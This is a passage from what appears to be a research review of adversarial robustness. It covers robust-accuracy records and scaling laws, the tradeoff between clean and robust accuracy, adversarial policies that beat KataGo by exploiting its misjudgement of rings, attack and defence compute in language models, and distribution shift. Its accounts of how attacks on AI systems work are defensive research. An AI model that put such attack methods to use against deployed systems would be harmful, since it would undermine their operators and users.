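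| Network | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and others | 2017 | 87% | 44.04% | Training on PGD attacks |
| Carmon and others | 2019 | | 59.53% | Extra unlabelled images |
| Zekai Wang and others | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% | 50 million generated images |
| Peng and others | 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% | Modified WideResNet |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 300 million generated images, larger network |
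| Amini and colleagues | 2024 | 93.63% | 75.28% | A filter added to the previous network after training |
| Wu and colleagues | 2025 | 95.76% | 74.97% | Large vision transformer, five times as many passes through the data |

The network by Amini and colleagues was still first on RobustBench in July 2026, according to *VanillaBench*, though the leaderboard listed no networks newer than 2024. The network by Wu and colleagues scores within a third of a point of it and has higher clean accuracy.

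Generated images account for much of the increase. Debenedetti and colleagues trained 320 networks with different sizes, losses, attacks and data, then fitted a model to predict robust accuracy from these choices. The most useful predictors were whether training included generated images, which loss it used and how many parameters the network had. Wu and colleagues isolated the effect of the data by training the same vision transformer on different mixtures of photographs and generated images. Using 90% generated images instead of only the original 50,000 photographs raised robust accuracy under PGD from 56.9% to 73.8% and clean accuracy from 77.2% to 94.4%. The diffusion models that produce these images need no extra photographs for training, so the benefit seems to come from giving the classifier fewer chances to memorise.

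Larger networks and more computation brought further gains, especially when researchers balanced the two well. Bartoldson and colleagues found that the network by Zekai Wang and others was too large for the amount of data it had seen. With the same amount of training computation, a network less than a third of the size reached 71.59% robust accuracy. Wu and colleagues raised robust accuracy from 71.3% to 72.2% by only enlarging the network, and to 72.5% by only tripling the amount of training. Combining a larger network with much longer training raised it to 74.97%.

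Small networks have improved much less. *Robust Alignment* (2026) lists two methods, from 2020 and 2023, that reach robust accuracies of only 50.1% and 49.4% on an 18-layer network, with clean accuracies of 81% to 82%. Their robust accuracy is about six points higher than that of the 2017 network, but their clean accuracy is lower. Better training methods have helped, but data and computation explain more of the improvement.

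### Scores that need more checking

Amini and colleagues' method deserves some suspicion. For each channel inside an adversarially trained network, they measured the average signal over the training images. They then added a filter that replaces any signal close to that average with the average itself. They reason that small variations around the average carry little information about the label, but an attacker can exploit them. The filter barely changes clean accuracy and needs no further training, but its slope is zero wherever it acts, and they acknowledge that it masks gradients. The improvement also appeared under black-box attacks, which is encouraging. However, they tested an attack designed for the filter on only a small network, so 73.71%, the result without the filter, is the safer figure for the state of the art.

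An unusual defence called "ensemble everything everywhere", which combines predictions from several layers and noisy image resolutions, seemed to have 62% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) reduced this to 11% with standard adaptive attacks. They corrected a bug in their first version that had made the changes to the images ten times too large.

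In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026), Habibi, Ziu and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 76.63% without using any adversarial examples in training. Their network's units behave like coupled oscillators that start in random states and pull one another into step. But images made to fool an ordinary ResNet-50, within the same perturbation budget, reduced the network's accuracy to 70.59%. Its true robust accuracy can therefore be no higher than about 70.6%, and an attack made for this network might lower it much further. Habibi and colleagues say that stronger attacks may do so. The result would still be important if it held up, because their network takes far less computation to train.

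Huang and colleagues made a smaller but more dependable advance in 2026. A diffusion model must recognise what is in a noisy image to clean it up, so its internal activity contains useful features. Huang and colleagues added a term to adversarial training that rewards a classifier for developing similar features. With 50 million generated images, this raised a vision transformer's robust accuracy from 71.31% to 72.03% and its clean accuracy from 94.35% to 95.13%. Imitating a network that had only learned to classify noisy images did not help, which suggests learning to generate images matters. The method adds no computation when the classifier is in use.

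### ImageNet

Progress on ImageNet has been faster in recent years. At the usual ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reported a leading robust accuracy of 47.60%. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023), Singh, Croce and Hein found that minor changes made a large difference, especially using a few convolutional layers in place of the layer that first cuts an image into patches. By 2024, the best network available to Amini and colleagues had reached 59.56%. Their filter raised this to 62.12%, which was still the top ImageNet score on RobustBench in July 2026.

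The highest result, 71.0%, is not on that list. Wang and colleagues reached it by training a network with a billion parameters on more than a billion web images. To reduce the computation, they did most of the training on small images with weak attacks and finished with a much shorter period on larger images with stronger attacks. In a test on a smaller network, halving the width and height of the images for the first stage cut computation by about 75% and lowered robust accuracy by only two points. The large network also resisted ℓ2 changes well, although it was trained only against ℓ∞ attacks. Its clean accuracy is 83.9%, about ten points above that of the leading network of 2022.

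### Diminishing returns

Two groups have tried to predict how far more computation could take CIFAR-10 networks. Debenedetti and colleagues took the best of their 320 networks at each level of training computation and fitted the curve

robust accuracy = C × (computation)^0.01.

With an exponent this small, ten times as much computation multiplies accuracy by only 10^0.01, or about 1.02. A network at 70% would rise to 71.6%, and a thousand times the computation would bring it to 75%. Electricity use rises almost in proportion to computation. The curve fits only loosely, and the experiments used at most a million generated images, so the curve is more reliable as evidence that accuracy grows slowly than as a forecast of particular scores.

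Bartoldson and colleagues separated the size of the network from the amount of data. In its simplest form, their law for the loss is

loss = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants that they estimated from their experiments. Enlarging the network shrinks the first term, and adding data shrinks the second. Nothing shrinks E, so the loss levels off. A fuller version also accounts for how closely the generated images resemble real ones. Even with perfect images and unlimited computation, it predicts that robust accuracy will level off at about 90%.

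Getting close to that limit would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. That is up to a billion times the computation behind their own record, which took more than 10²¹ operations. The law helped them choose the settings for that record, which is good evidence that it holds near the range they tested, but extending it across nine more powers of ten is much riskier.

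The 90% limit is a prediction about one kind of training on one data set. Both groups studied WideResNets trained in much the same way, so their curves don't show what a better method could achieve. The curves also don't apply to ImageNet, where Wang and colleagues gained more than eleven points over the previous record, largely by increasing scale.

### Images that people misread too

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected a simpler cause for the limit, namely that some attacked images no longer matched their labels. Their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three team members and GPT-4 tried to label those images.

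On average, the raters labelled about 64% of them correctly. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 correctly too, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. That left 727 invalid images. In 39% of these, most raters chose the same wrong label as the network, because the attack had made the image look like another animal or vehicle. The rest no longer showed a clear object.

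The exact figures are uncertain. All three people who viewed the images worked on the project, and they also misread some of the unaltered versions, so the attack didn't cause all their mistakes. People might also do worse against an attack designed to fool them, which this one wasn't. But the main finding is persuasive because anyone can check it by looking at the images. Changes of eight brightness steps that target a standard network often look like harmless noise to people, but to fool a robust network, the attacker may have to change what the picture appears to show.

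A score of 100% is therefore the wrong target at this budget, because a network could reach it only by labelling as "horse" pictures in which people see a deer. On this evidence, a network whose labels matched people's would score only about 90%. Leaving out the 727 invalid images raises the best network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. This favours the network, since it removes only images that the network got wrong, but people are still 17 points ahead. Invalid images explain part of the network's remaining error, but most of it is real failure.

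### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually report clean accuracy without giving a standard network's accuracy for comparison. *VanillaBench* compares each of the 186 robust networks on RobustBench with the best standard network for the same images and with a standard network of the same or a similar architecture. The table gives the average difference in percentage points.

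| Images and budget | Robust networks | Against the best standard network | Against a similar architecture | Against exactly the same architecture | Ten most robust, against the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | −12.0 | −7.6 | −7.9 | −5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | −7.7 | −3.5 | −4.0 | −5.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | −29.5 | −17.5 | −14.0 | −21.2 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | −17.9 | −8.5 | −8.5 | −13.1 |

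For someone choosing a system to deploy, the relevant comparison is with the best standard network, because that is what they would otherwise use. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the best standard network is 99.5% accurate and the most robust network is 93.6% accurate, so the robust one makes about 13 times as many mistakes. Adversarial training accounts for only part of this gap, because the best standard networks often have newer designs or more training data.

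Comparing networks with the same architecture comes closer to isolating the effect of adversarial training. In the same-architecture column, adversarially trained networks score on average about eight points lower than standard ones on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The comparison is still imperfect because about half of the architectures had no published standard result, so *VanillaBench* substitutes a related network, and the published results come from different training recipes. The averages also include many old networks.

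The cost on CIFAR-10 has fallen while robustness has risen. Gilmer and colleagues' comparison of gains and losses shows how much this matters. On AutoAttack's figures, attackers would have to supply about 15% of all inputs before the defence by Mądry and colleagues raised overall accuracy above that of RobustBench's standard model. For the one by Bartoldson and colleagues, which loses only 1.1 points of clean accuracy, the threshold is

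1.1 / (1.1 + 73.7) ≈ 1.5%.

If the best standard network gets nothing right under attack, an adversarially trained network is more accurate overall when more than about 7% of inputs are attacked. Adversarial training is now worth considering for systems that attackers target only occasionally, as long as the attackers make only small changes to the inputs.

### Must accuracy and robustness conflict?

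Tsipras and others argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) that some loss of clean accuracy is unavoidable, however good the training. Their example was an artificial dataset with two classes. One strong feature indicates the right class, for example, 95% of the time, and no attack within the budget can reverse it. Many weak features are each slightly correlated with the right class. Together they indicate it more than 99% of the time, but an attacker can reverse them all by changing each one slightly.

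The conflict comes from inputs on which the strong feature indicates class A and the weak features indicate class B. In unaltered data, such an input nearly always belongs to B, because the weak features are hardly ever wrong together. Under attack, it usually belongs to A, and the attacker has reversed the weak features. The classifier receives the same numbers in both cases and has to give the same answer. If the strong feature is right with probability p and the classifier's error on unaltered data is at most e, then

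robust accuracy ≤ e × p / (1 − p).

If the strong feature matches the label 95% of the time (p) and a classifier's error rate without an attack is 1% (e), its accuracy under attack cannot exceed 19%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without an attack. This tradeoff between standard and robust accuracy remains however much training data is available.

The proof is sound, but it doesn't establish how closely photographs resemble this data. Pang and others replied in 2022 that the conflict comes partly from the usual definition of robustness, which requires a model to give the same answer for every change within the budget, even when the change may alter the right answer. The invalid images that Bartoldson and colleagues found are examples of this. People do well on the valid images with and without the attack, so those images must contain enough robust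 information for high accuracy in both cases.

Experiments also suggest that much of the observed conflict between clean and robust accuracy comes from limited data and imperfect methods. When Wu and colleagues added generated images, both rose by about 17 points. Huang and colleagues raised both without generated images: on a WideResNet, clean accuracy rose from 84.6% to 89.2% and robust accuracy from 55.3% to 57.7%. A conflict can remain once the data, network and method are fixed, as TRADES assumes, but researchers have repeatedly improved the best available combination of clean and robust accuracy. The main reason for caution is CIFAR-100, where even the ten most robust networks average 75% clean accuracy, compared with 96% for the best standard network.

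### Is this progress?

Between 2017 and 2024, the error rate under attack on CIFAR-10 fell from 56% to 26%, and the error rate on ordinary images roughly halved. The improvement is larger at smaller attack budgets. The vision transformer that Huang and colleagues trained gets 91.7% of images right when an attacker can change each pixel value by up to two brightness steps, close to its accuracy of 95.1% on unaltered images. These networks rely on adversarial training rather than on hiding their gradients, and AutoAttack tests them all in the same way. Rando and colleagues are right that the problem remains unsolved, but research has made progress on it.

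The progress has been expensive, though, and much of it came from generative models and computing power developed for other purposes. A controlled comparison could show how much robustness research contributed. Researchers would use a 2017 method and a current one to train the same network on the same images with the same amount of computation, then attack both versions with equal effort. If the older method came within a few points of the newer one, most of the progress would be due to data and scale.

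A network would settle the larger dispute if it reached about 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, matched the clean accuracy of a standard network with the same architecture, needed no more computation than today's record holders, and withstood attacks that independent researchers had designed for it. This would show that the problem as posed can be solved with a reasonable amount of computation. If researchers instead used a thousand times more computation and gained only the few points that the scaling laws predict, and no new method did better, critics would have good reason to call adversarial training a dead end.

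## Do more capable systems become robust without special work?

Adversarial training makes a network much more expensive to train, which would be a poor use of money if better models became robust anyway. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* calls this possibility a "glimmer of hope". On this view, adversarial examples are a symptom of incompetence. A network that identifies cats by faint patterns in the pixels hasn't really learned what a cat looks like, and the attacker exposes that. A human-level network might represent the world at least as well as people do, and would then be no easier to fool.

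Some evidence supports the view that more capable systems become robust without special work. Pretraining, in which a network first learns from a large general data set, makes image classifiers more robust. Bubeck and Sellke's law implies that small networks can't be smooth, so some of today's fragility may disappear as networks grow. If this view is right, funders can leave robustness to the companies already building better models.

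### A game in which skill should bring robustness

Testing whether greater capability brings robustness requires a system already far better than people at its task, such as one of the best Go programs. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

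KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, learns by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with a search. The network suggests moves and estimates each player's chance of winning. The search plays out the suggested moves and uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

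Go is a favourable test of the view that more capable systems become robust without special work. A Go program always trains against an opponent that is trying to win, whereas an image classifier normally trains without an attacker. Go is also zero-sum, so one player's gain is the other's loss and playing well does not conflict with resisting an opponent. Idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a strategy that nobody can exploit. The attacker can make only legal moves, a much tighter restriction than most real attackers face. If superhuman skill does not bring robustness in Go, there is less reason to expect it to do so elsewhere.

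### How a weak player beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, called an adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to the weights. An untrained adversary would have lost every game against full-strength KataGo, so it started against older versions and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

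The first adversary was trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo and won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then gave KataGo a rule against such passes, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

They trained a second adversary against this defended version, using about 14% of KataGo's training computation. It also beat the undefended version in 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Amateurs can beat this adversary because it wins by exploiting one weakness in KataGo and is otherwise bad at Go.

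In the attack shown on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary places a group of stones that KataGo surrounds, so that KataGo's own stones form a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but does not take them. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often until one move before it loses the ring.

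KataGo's creator, David Wu, offers an explanation in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. A group is safe if it encloses two "eyes", empty points that the opponent can't fill. An eye is usually false if the opponent holds two or more of the four points diagonally next to it. This rule of thumb works for ordinary groups but fails for groups that loop back on themselves. Such groups are rare in self-play, so the network has little chance to learn the exception, whereas people usually understand it once someone explains it.

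People can also learn the attack. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. The adversary also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two superhuman programs it had never trained against.

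KataGo was incompetent at judging rings, as a defender of the hopeful view could point out. But if every exploitable fault counts as incompetence, competent systems are robust by definition and the view can't be tested. KataGo's strength in ordinary play didn't reveal the fault, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited it in three years of public use. A better reply is that KataGo plays only Go, and a more general system might learn concepts that carry over to unusual cases. The Go experiments can't rule that out, and Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

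*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports a similar result in a card game. Agents that were closely matched against each other were 28 points apart when each faced an opponent trained to exploit it. The researchers trained only one such opponent per agent, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

### Defending KataGo

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a ring was forming. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 games against a new KataGo network at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against that network at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

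In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences, training new adversaries against each. The table also includes a result for the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, taken from the project's page on *Positional adversarial training*.

| Defence | Visits per move by the defended program | Games won by a new adversary |
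|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 network | 512 | 91% |
| Same network, different adversary | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same network and adversary as the previous row | 65,536 | 27% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 512 | 81% |
| Same network, different adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer in place of a convolutional network | 65,536 | 78% |

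All but one of these adversaries captured rings. The exception, which won 91% of its games, got KataGo to give away two stones when a rule against repeating earlier positions stopped it from recapturing. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer writes that the network's predictions for these positions stay the same when the rule changes. The rule almost never matters, so the network seems to have learned to ignore it. The mistake is only two or three moves deep, so search can correct it more easily than a mistake about a ring.

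In the nine-round defence, Tseng and colleagues alternately trained an adversary to beat the program and the program to beat the adversary. The program quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against each adversary, but the next adversary found a slightly different kind of ring. People find these variants about equally easy to defend against. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits had used less than 5% as much computation as the program it beat, though it won only 4% at 4,096 visits.

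Researchers built a Go program with a vision transformer to test whether the weakness came from convolutional networks, which process the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. The program reached the level of top human players but lost to the same kind of attack. Even the original adversary, which had never trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits.

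Tseng and colleagues conclude that attackers have the advantage. The defences did increase the computation needed for an attack, however, and learning to resist a known adversary took little computation. Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them. The team therefore suggests looking for faster ways to generate many different attacks to train on, or replacing self-play with methods that expose a program to a wider range of opponents.

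Later work has improved the networks without settling whether they are robust. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers so that it can relate distant parts of the board. In 720 games from positions that already contained a ring, the original adversary beat this network 23.9% of the time and a purely convolutional one 70.4% of the time. But Ju, Wu and colleagues did not train a new adversary against their network, and the earlier defences failed against newly trained adversaries.

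The KataGo project released transformer networks in July 2026 that are stronger than all its earlier ones. Its public log includes the gain in playing strength but no test against a new adversary. In the Go Magic interview, Wu says KataGo now evaluates the vast majority of the problem positions correctly, but the underlying research problem is "still unsolved".

### Size with and without robust training

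Games give only a few examples of highly capable systems, so researchers have also compared models of different sizes. For image models, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) fitted the line

attack success (%) = 141.18 − 13.39 × log₁₀(number of parameters).

Each tenfold increase in network size lowers the attack success rate by about 13 percentage points. The line gives 42% for a network with 25 million parameters and 21% for one with a billion. The line would reach zero at about 35 billion parameters, so the trend probably flattens before then.

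This is the best evidence here for the hopeful view, but the "attacks" were random perturbations, masks, added objects, and collections of corrupted or unusually drawn images. None used the gradient to search for an error, as PGD does, so the trend may not hold against PGD. The models also differed in design and training method, so size may not explain the whole trend.

When networks also train on attacks, larger networks and more data improve robustness more reliably. FAR.AI cites Xie and others, who found that deeper networks had higher robust accuracy but about the same clean accuracy. It also cites Carmon and others, who found that extra unlabelled images raised robust accuracy more than clean accuracy. The scaling laws for adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks also show robustness improving with scale, although with steeply diminishing returns.

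*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) tested language models on tasks such as detecting spam. Without adversarial training, larger models were harder to attack on some tasks but not on others. With adversarial training, larger models needed fewer examples to learn a defence and were often better at resisting a kind of attack they had not trained on. They still used more computation in total because each example required more.

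*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured how much adversarial training is enough. The researchers fixed their target and method of analysis in advance. A model had to reduce the success of a gradient-guided attack to 10% or less while staying within two points of its original accuracy. The computation needed, D, grew with the number of parameters, N, as

D ∝ N^0.60.

A model ten times as large therefore needed about four times as much computation for defence and ten times as much for pretraining, so defensive computation as a share of pretraining computation fell to about 40% of its earlier value. From the smallest model to the largest, the share fell from about 0.3% to 0.03%. The exponent is uncertain (the 95% interval is 0.42 to 0.78), but the share falls as models grow for any value in that range.

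Robust training took relatively little compute for larger models, but they still needed it. No model of any size reached the target when trained on a weaker attack instead. The hard part may be knowing which attacks to train on, as it was in Go, and making the models larger did not solve that problem.

### More computation at answer time

A model can also use extra computation when it answers, which in Go means more search. The adversary's win rate against undefended KataGo fell from 97.3% at 4,096 visits to 82% at a million and 72% at ten million. About 2,400 times as much search lowered the win rate by only 25 points. Ten million visits can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The 82% and 72% figures come from 50 games each, so they could be off by more than ten points. *Adversarial policies in Go* lists positions from five games in which KataGo missed the right move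 even after a billion visits. Search relies on the network to suggest moves and judge positions, so it can inherit the network's blind spots.

Search seems to help more after some robust training. Against the December 2023 network, 16 times as much search cut the adversary's win rate from 65% to 27%. The adversary was different, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Another adversary won 56% of games against a later network with the larger amount of search.

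*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports a similar pattern for models that process both images and text. The researchers attacked versions of LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, using small image perturbations and full knowledge of the weights. At larger perturbation limits, extra computation did little to improve the robustness of a version whose image-processing part had received only light adversarial training. When they reduced the limit to 16/255, extra computation made that version noticeably more robust, and even models with no adversarial training benefited.

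Their explanation is that extra computation helps a model use what it has learned only if the attacked image is similar enough to its training data. Adversarial training makes attacked images more familiar to the model, and a smaller attack budget keeps them closer to ordinary images. A budget of 16/255 is four times the customary limit for ImageNet, so the benefit is not confined to tiny changes. But LLaVA-1.5 is much less capable than the leading models of 2026, so its results can't show how fragile those models are.

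### Whether attackers keep up

Defenders are not alone in using more computation. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* also measured how much an attacker needs to keep the same success rate as the defender does more adversarial training. For a model of a given size, the relationship was roughly

attacker's computation ∝ (defender's computation)ˢ, with s below 1.

If s were 0.5, for example, a defender who quadrupled adversarial training would only force the attacker to double its own computation. When both sides doubled their computation, attacks became more successful. But the attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and it may disappear in models larger than those tested. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* reports more favourable results, partly because it held the strength of the final attack fixed.

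FAR.AI proposed comparing how fast robustness and capability improve, to see whether the gap between them is closing or widening. The result can depend on how the gap is measured. For adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, the gap between clean and robust accuracy roughly halved between 2017 and 2024, but the networks still made about four times as many errors under attack as on clean images.

The cost of a successful attack is a more useful measure for a funder. Let A be the computation that a new attack, designed for a particular model, needs to reach a fixed success rate, and suppose that A grows with the size of the model as

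A ∝ Nᵃ.

If a is near zero, size gives no protection. If it is between 0 and 1, larger models take more effort to attack, but the effort grows more slowly than model size. For language-model safeguards, *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) found that a 14-fold increase in size raised the effort required for computation-heavy attacks about 20-fold, but for lighter attacks only 2.8-fold. These increases correspond to a ≈ 1.1 and a ≈ 0.4. An attacker can choose the easier method, so the lower value determines how much protection size gives.

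The hopeful view holds only if even the easiest successful attack on a model with no robust training takes a lot of resources, and if that amount grows faster than attackers' budgets. Researchers could test this by training new adversaries against several generations of undefended models and recording the fewest resources needed for a successful attack on each. If that amount rose steeply from one generation to the next, there would be little reason to fund robustness separately. If it rose steeply only in models with robust training, robustness work would still be necessary, but its share of the cost of building a model would shrink with each generation.

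## Does resistance to small perturbations predict behaviour in real use?

For a funder who wants safer systems, high robust accuracy matters only if networks that have it also fail less often outside the laboratory. Such networks might cope better with bad weather or unfamiliar scenes, resist attacks they never trained on, categorise images more like people do, or stop existing attackers. Researchers have studied all of these possibilities, with mixed results.

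### Fog, blur and random noise

ImageNet-C is a collection of ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, such as noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. Unlike adversarial perturbations, these corruptions do not depend on the network being tested.

Adversarial training can lower accuracy on ImageNet-C. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) compared published adversarially trained networks with standard ones of the same size. The adversarially trained networks were less accurate, scoring 29.1% against 39.2% with 50 layers and 35.0% against 45.0% with 152 layers. They did especially badly on images with fog or low contrast. Ford and colleagues found that training on random noise also reduced accuracy in severe fog.

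The result depends on the perturbation budget used in training. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions*, point out that earlier comparisons used published networks without adjusting the budget. They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 in several ways and tested it on CIFAR-10-C, which has the same kinds of corruption.

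| Training | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|
| Standard | 74.5% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 73.8% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ budget 1/255 | 82.7% |
| Adversarial, best ℓ2 budget | 83.4% |
| Random noise on half of the images | 85.0% |

Adversarial training with a perturbation budget of one brightness step raised accuracy on corrupted images by eight points, while the customary budget of eight steps slightly lowered it. Kireev and colleagues explain that a larger budget lowers accuracy on clean images more, and that this loss carries over to corrupted ones. A network chosen for its robust accuracy at 8/255 would therefore have done poorly on corrupted images. The benefit was much smaller on the larger photographs of a 100-class ImageNet subset, where even the best budget raised accuracy on corrupted images only from 47.5% to 48.4%.

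Training on random noise, which takes far less computation than training on attacks, did better still on CIFAR-10-C. The comparison somewhat favours noise training because the test includes noise among its corruptions. But Rusak and colleagues found that noise training also helped with the other corruptions in ImageNet-C, raising a ResNet-50's accuracy on them from 42.3% to 47.1%.

They then combined the two ideas by training a second network to find the kind of noise that caused the classifier the most errors, while the classifier learned to withstand it. The noise network could control how the noise values were distributed but not their overall strength, and it could not tailor a pattern to a particular image. With a version that allowed the noise in neighbouring pixels to vary together, accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 50.4%, and clean accuracy stayed at 76.1%. Training against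 an adversary can evidently improve accuracy on naturally damaged images if the adversary's changes resemble that damage.

According to *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), moving the nearest ℓ2 adversarial example further away provably makes a network more resistant to random noise. There is no such guarantee for changes that the ℓ2 norm measures badly, such as fog, which greatly alters a whole photograph.

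### Photographs from other sources

A system in use also receives undamaged photographs that differ from its training data in subject, setting or viewpoint. A distribution shift is any difference between a model's training data and the data it receives later. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions to see whether models robust to artificial changes were also robust to natural shifts.

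A fair comparison has to allow for ordinary accuracy. Suppose one model drops from 80% on the usual test images to 75% on new ones, while another drops from 90% to 76%. The second is still more accurate on the new images, but the first has lost less. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted a curve, β, that predicts a standard model's accuracy on the new images from its accuracy on the usual ones. They defined a model's effective robustness as

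ρ = (accuracy on the new images) − β(accuracy on the usual images).

A positive ρ means that the model does better than a standard model of equal ordinary accuracy would. It may still do worse than the standard model it replaced, so they also computed relative robustness:

τ = (accuracy of the robust model on the new images) − (accuracy of its standard counterpart on the same images).

ImageNetV2 is a new set of photographs that researchers collected by repeating the original ImageNet procedure. Across the models with robust training or extra data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had almost no correlation with resistance to attack (−0.05) and only a weak correlation with resistance to image corruptions (0.24).

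Taori and colleagues also tested models on short runs of video frames that look nearly identical to a person, scoring each model on the frame it handled worst. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one collection and 4.9 on another, so resistance to tiny artificial changes did carry over to tiny natural ones. However, their relative robustness was −8.5 and −0.7 points. Their lower ordinary accuracy more than cancelled the benefit, so a standard model would have been a better choice for this task.

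Liu, Dong and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer networks in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023). Each pair of figures gives the accuracy of a standard network, then that of an adversarially trained one with the same architecture.

| Test images | ResNet-50 (convolutional) | ConvNeXt-L (large, convolutional) | ViT-B (vision transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|
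| Usual ImageNet test | 75.9%, 66.1% | 84.3%, 78.1% | 75.8%, 73.4% |
| ImageNetV2 | 63.3%, 53.0% | 74.2%, 66.2% | 61.6%, 60.4% |
| ObjectNet: odd backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints | 17.9%, 9.1% | 27.1%, 17.7% | 13.2%, 12.7% |
| ImageNet-A: photographs that had fooled a ResNet-50 | 0.1%, 2.6% | 41.3%, 14.1% | 11.4%, 8.9% |
| ImageNet-R: art, cartoons and other renditions | 35.4%, 40.3% | 53.5%, 59.4% | 32.8%, 50.7% |

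Adversarial training lowered accuracy on nearly every collection of ordinary photographs, and for ConvNeXt-L the loss grew as the photographs became less familiar, from 6 points on the usual test to 8 on ImageNetV2, 9 on ObjectNet and 27 on ImageNet-A. The ResNet-50 gained accuracy on ImageNet-A, but only because other researchers had built that collection from a standard ResNet-50's mistakes. On ImageNet-C, the standard ConvNeXt-L made 45% as many errors as AlexNet, the old reference network, and the adversarially trained one made 59% as many.

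Changes of style were the exception, as all three adversarially trained networks were better at recognising drawings and cartoons. Liu and colleagues measured how much fine detail each network needed and found that adversarially trained ones relied more on broad shapes. Relying on shape would help with a cartoon, which keeps an object's shape but not its texture. It might also explain why they had trouble with fog, which hides broad patterns more than it disturbs fine ones.

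The vision transformer lost little accuracy and improved slightly on ImageNet-C. Liu and colleagues suggest that the attacks acted as extra training data, which a transformer needs more than a convolutional network does. But the same transformer pretrained on a larger set of photographs beat the adversarially trained one on all ten of their collections, scoring 56.8% against 50.7% on ImageNet-R.

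Other work also favours data over robust training as a remedy for natural shifts. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports that ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy under many shifts, and that better pretraining data sometimes narrows the gap between the two, while changing the architecture may not. The gains can be small. The best model that Taori and colleagues tested was trained on 300 million images, but it reduced the drop on ImageNetV2 only from 8.6 points to 7.5. CLIP, a later model trained on images and their captions, was much more robust to distribution shift, and *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) cites evidence that the main reason was the variety of its training data.

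Croce and colleagues, however, found that among networks trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, those with higher robust accuracy were also more accurate on new photographs and on photographs from another source. But they mostly compared robust networks with one another, and among those networks clean accuracy tends to rise with robust accuracy, so higher clean accuracy could account for the whole trend.

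A system in use should also detect inputs unlike its training data, so that a person can take over. The simplest method is to flag inputs on which the network has low confidence. Croce and colleagues tested this on pictures outside the CIFAR-10 classes, such as textures and house numbers. Networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks detected these pictures less reliably than a standard network, while those trained against ℓ2 attacks did about as well as the standard one.

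### Attacks outside the training budget

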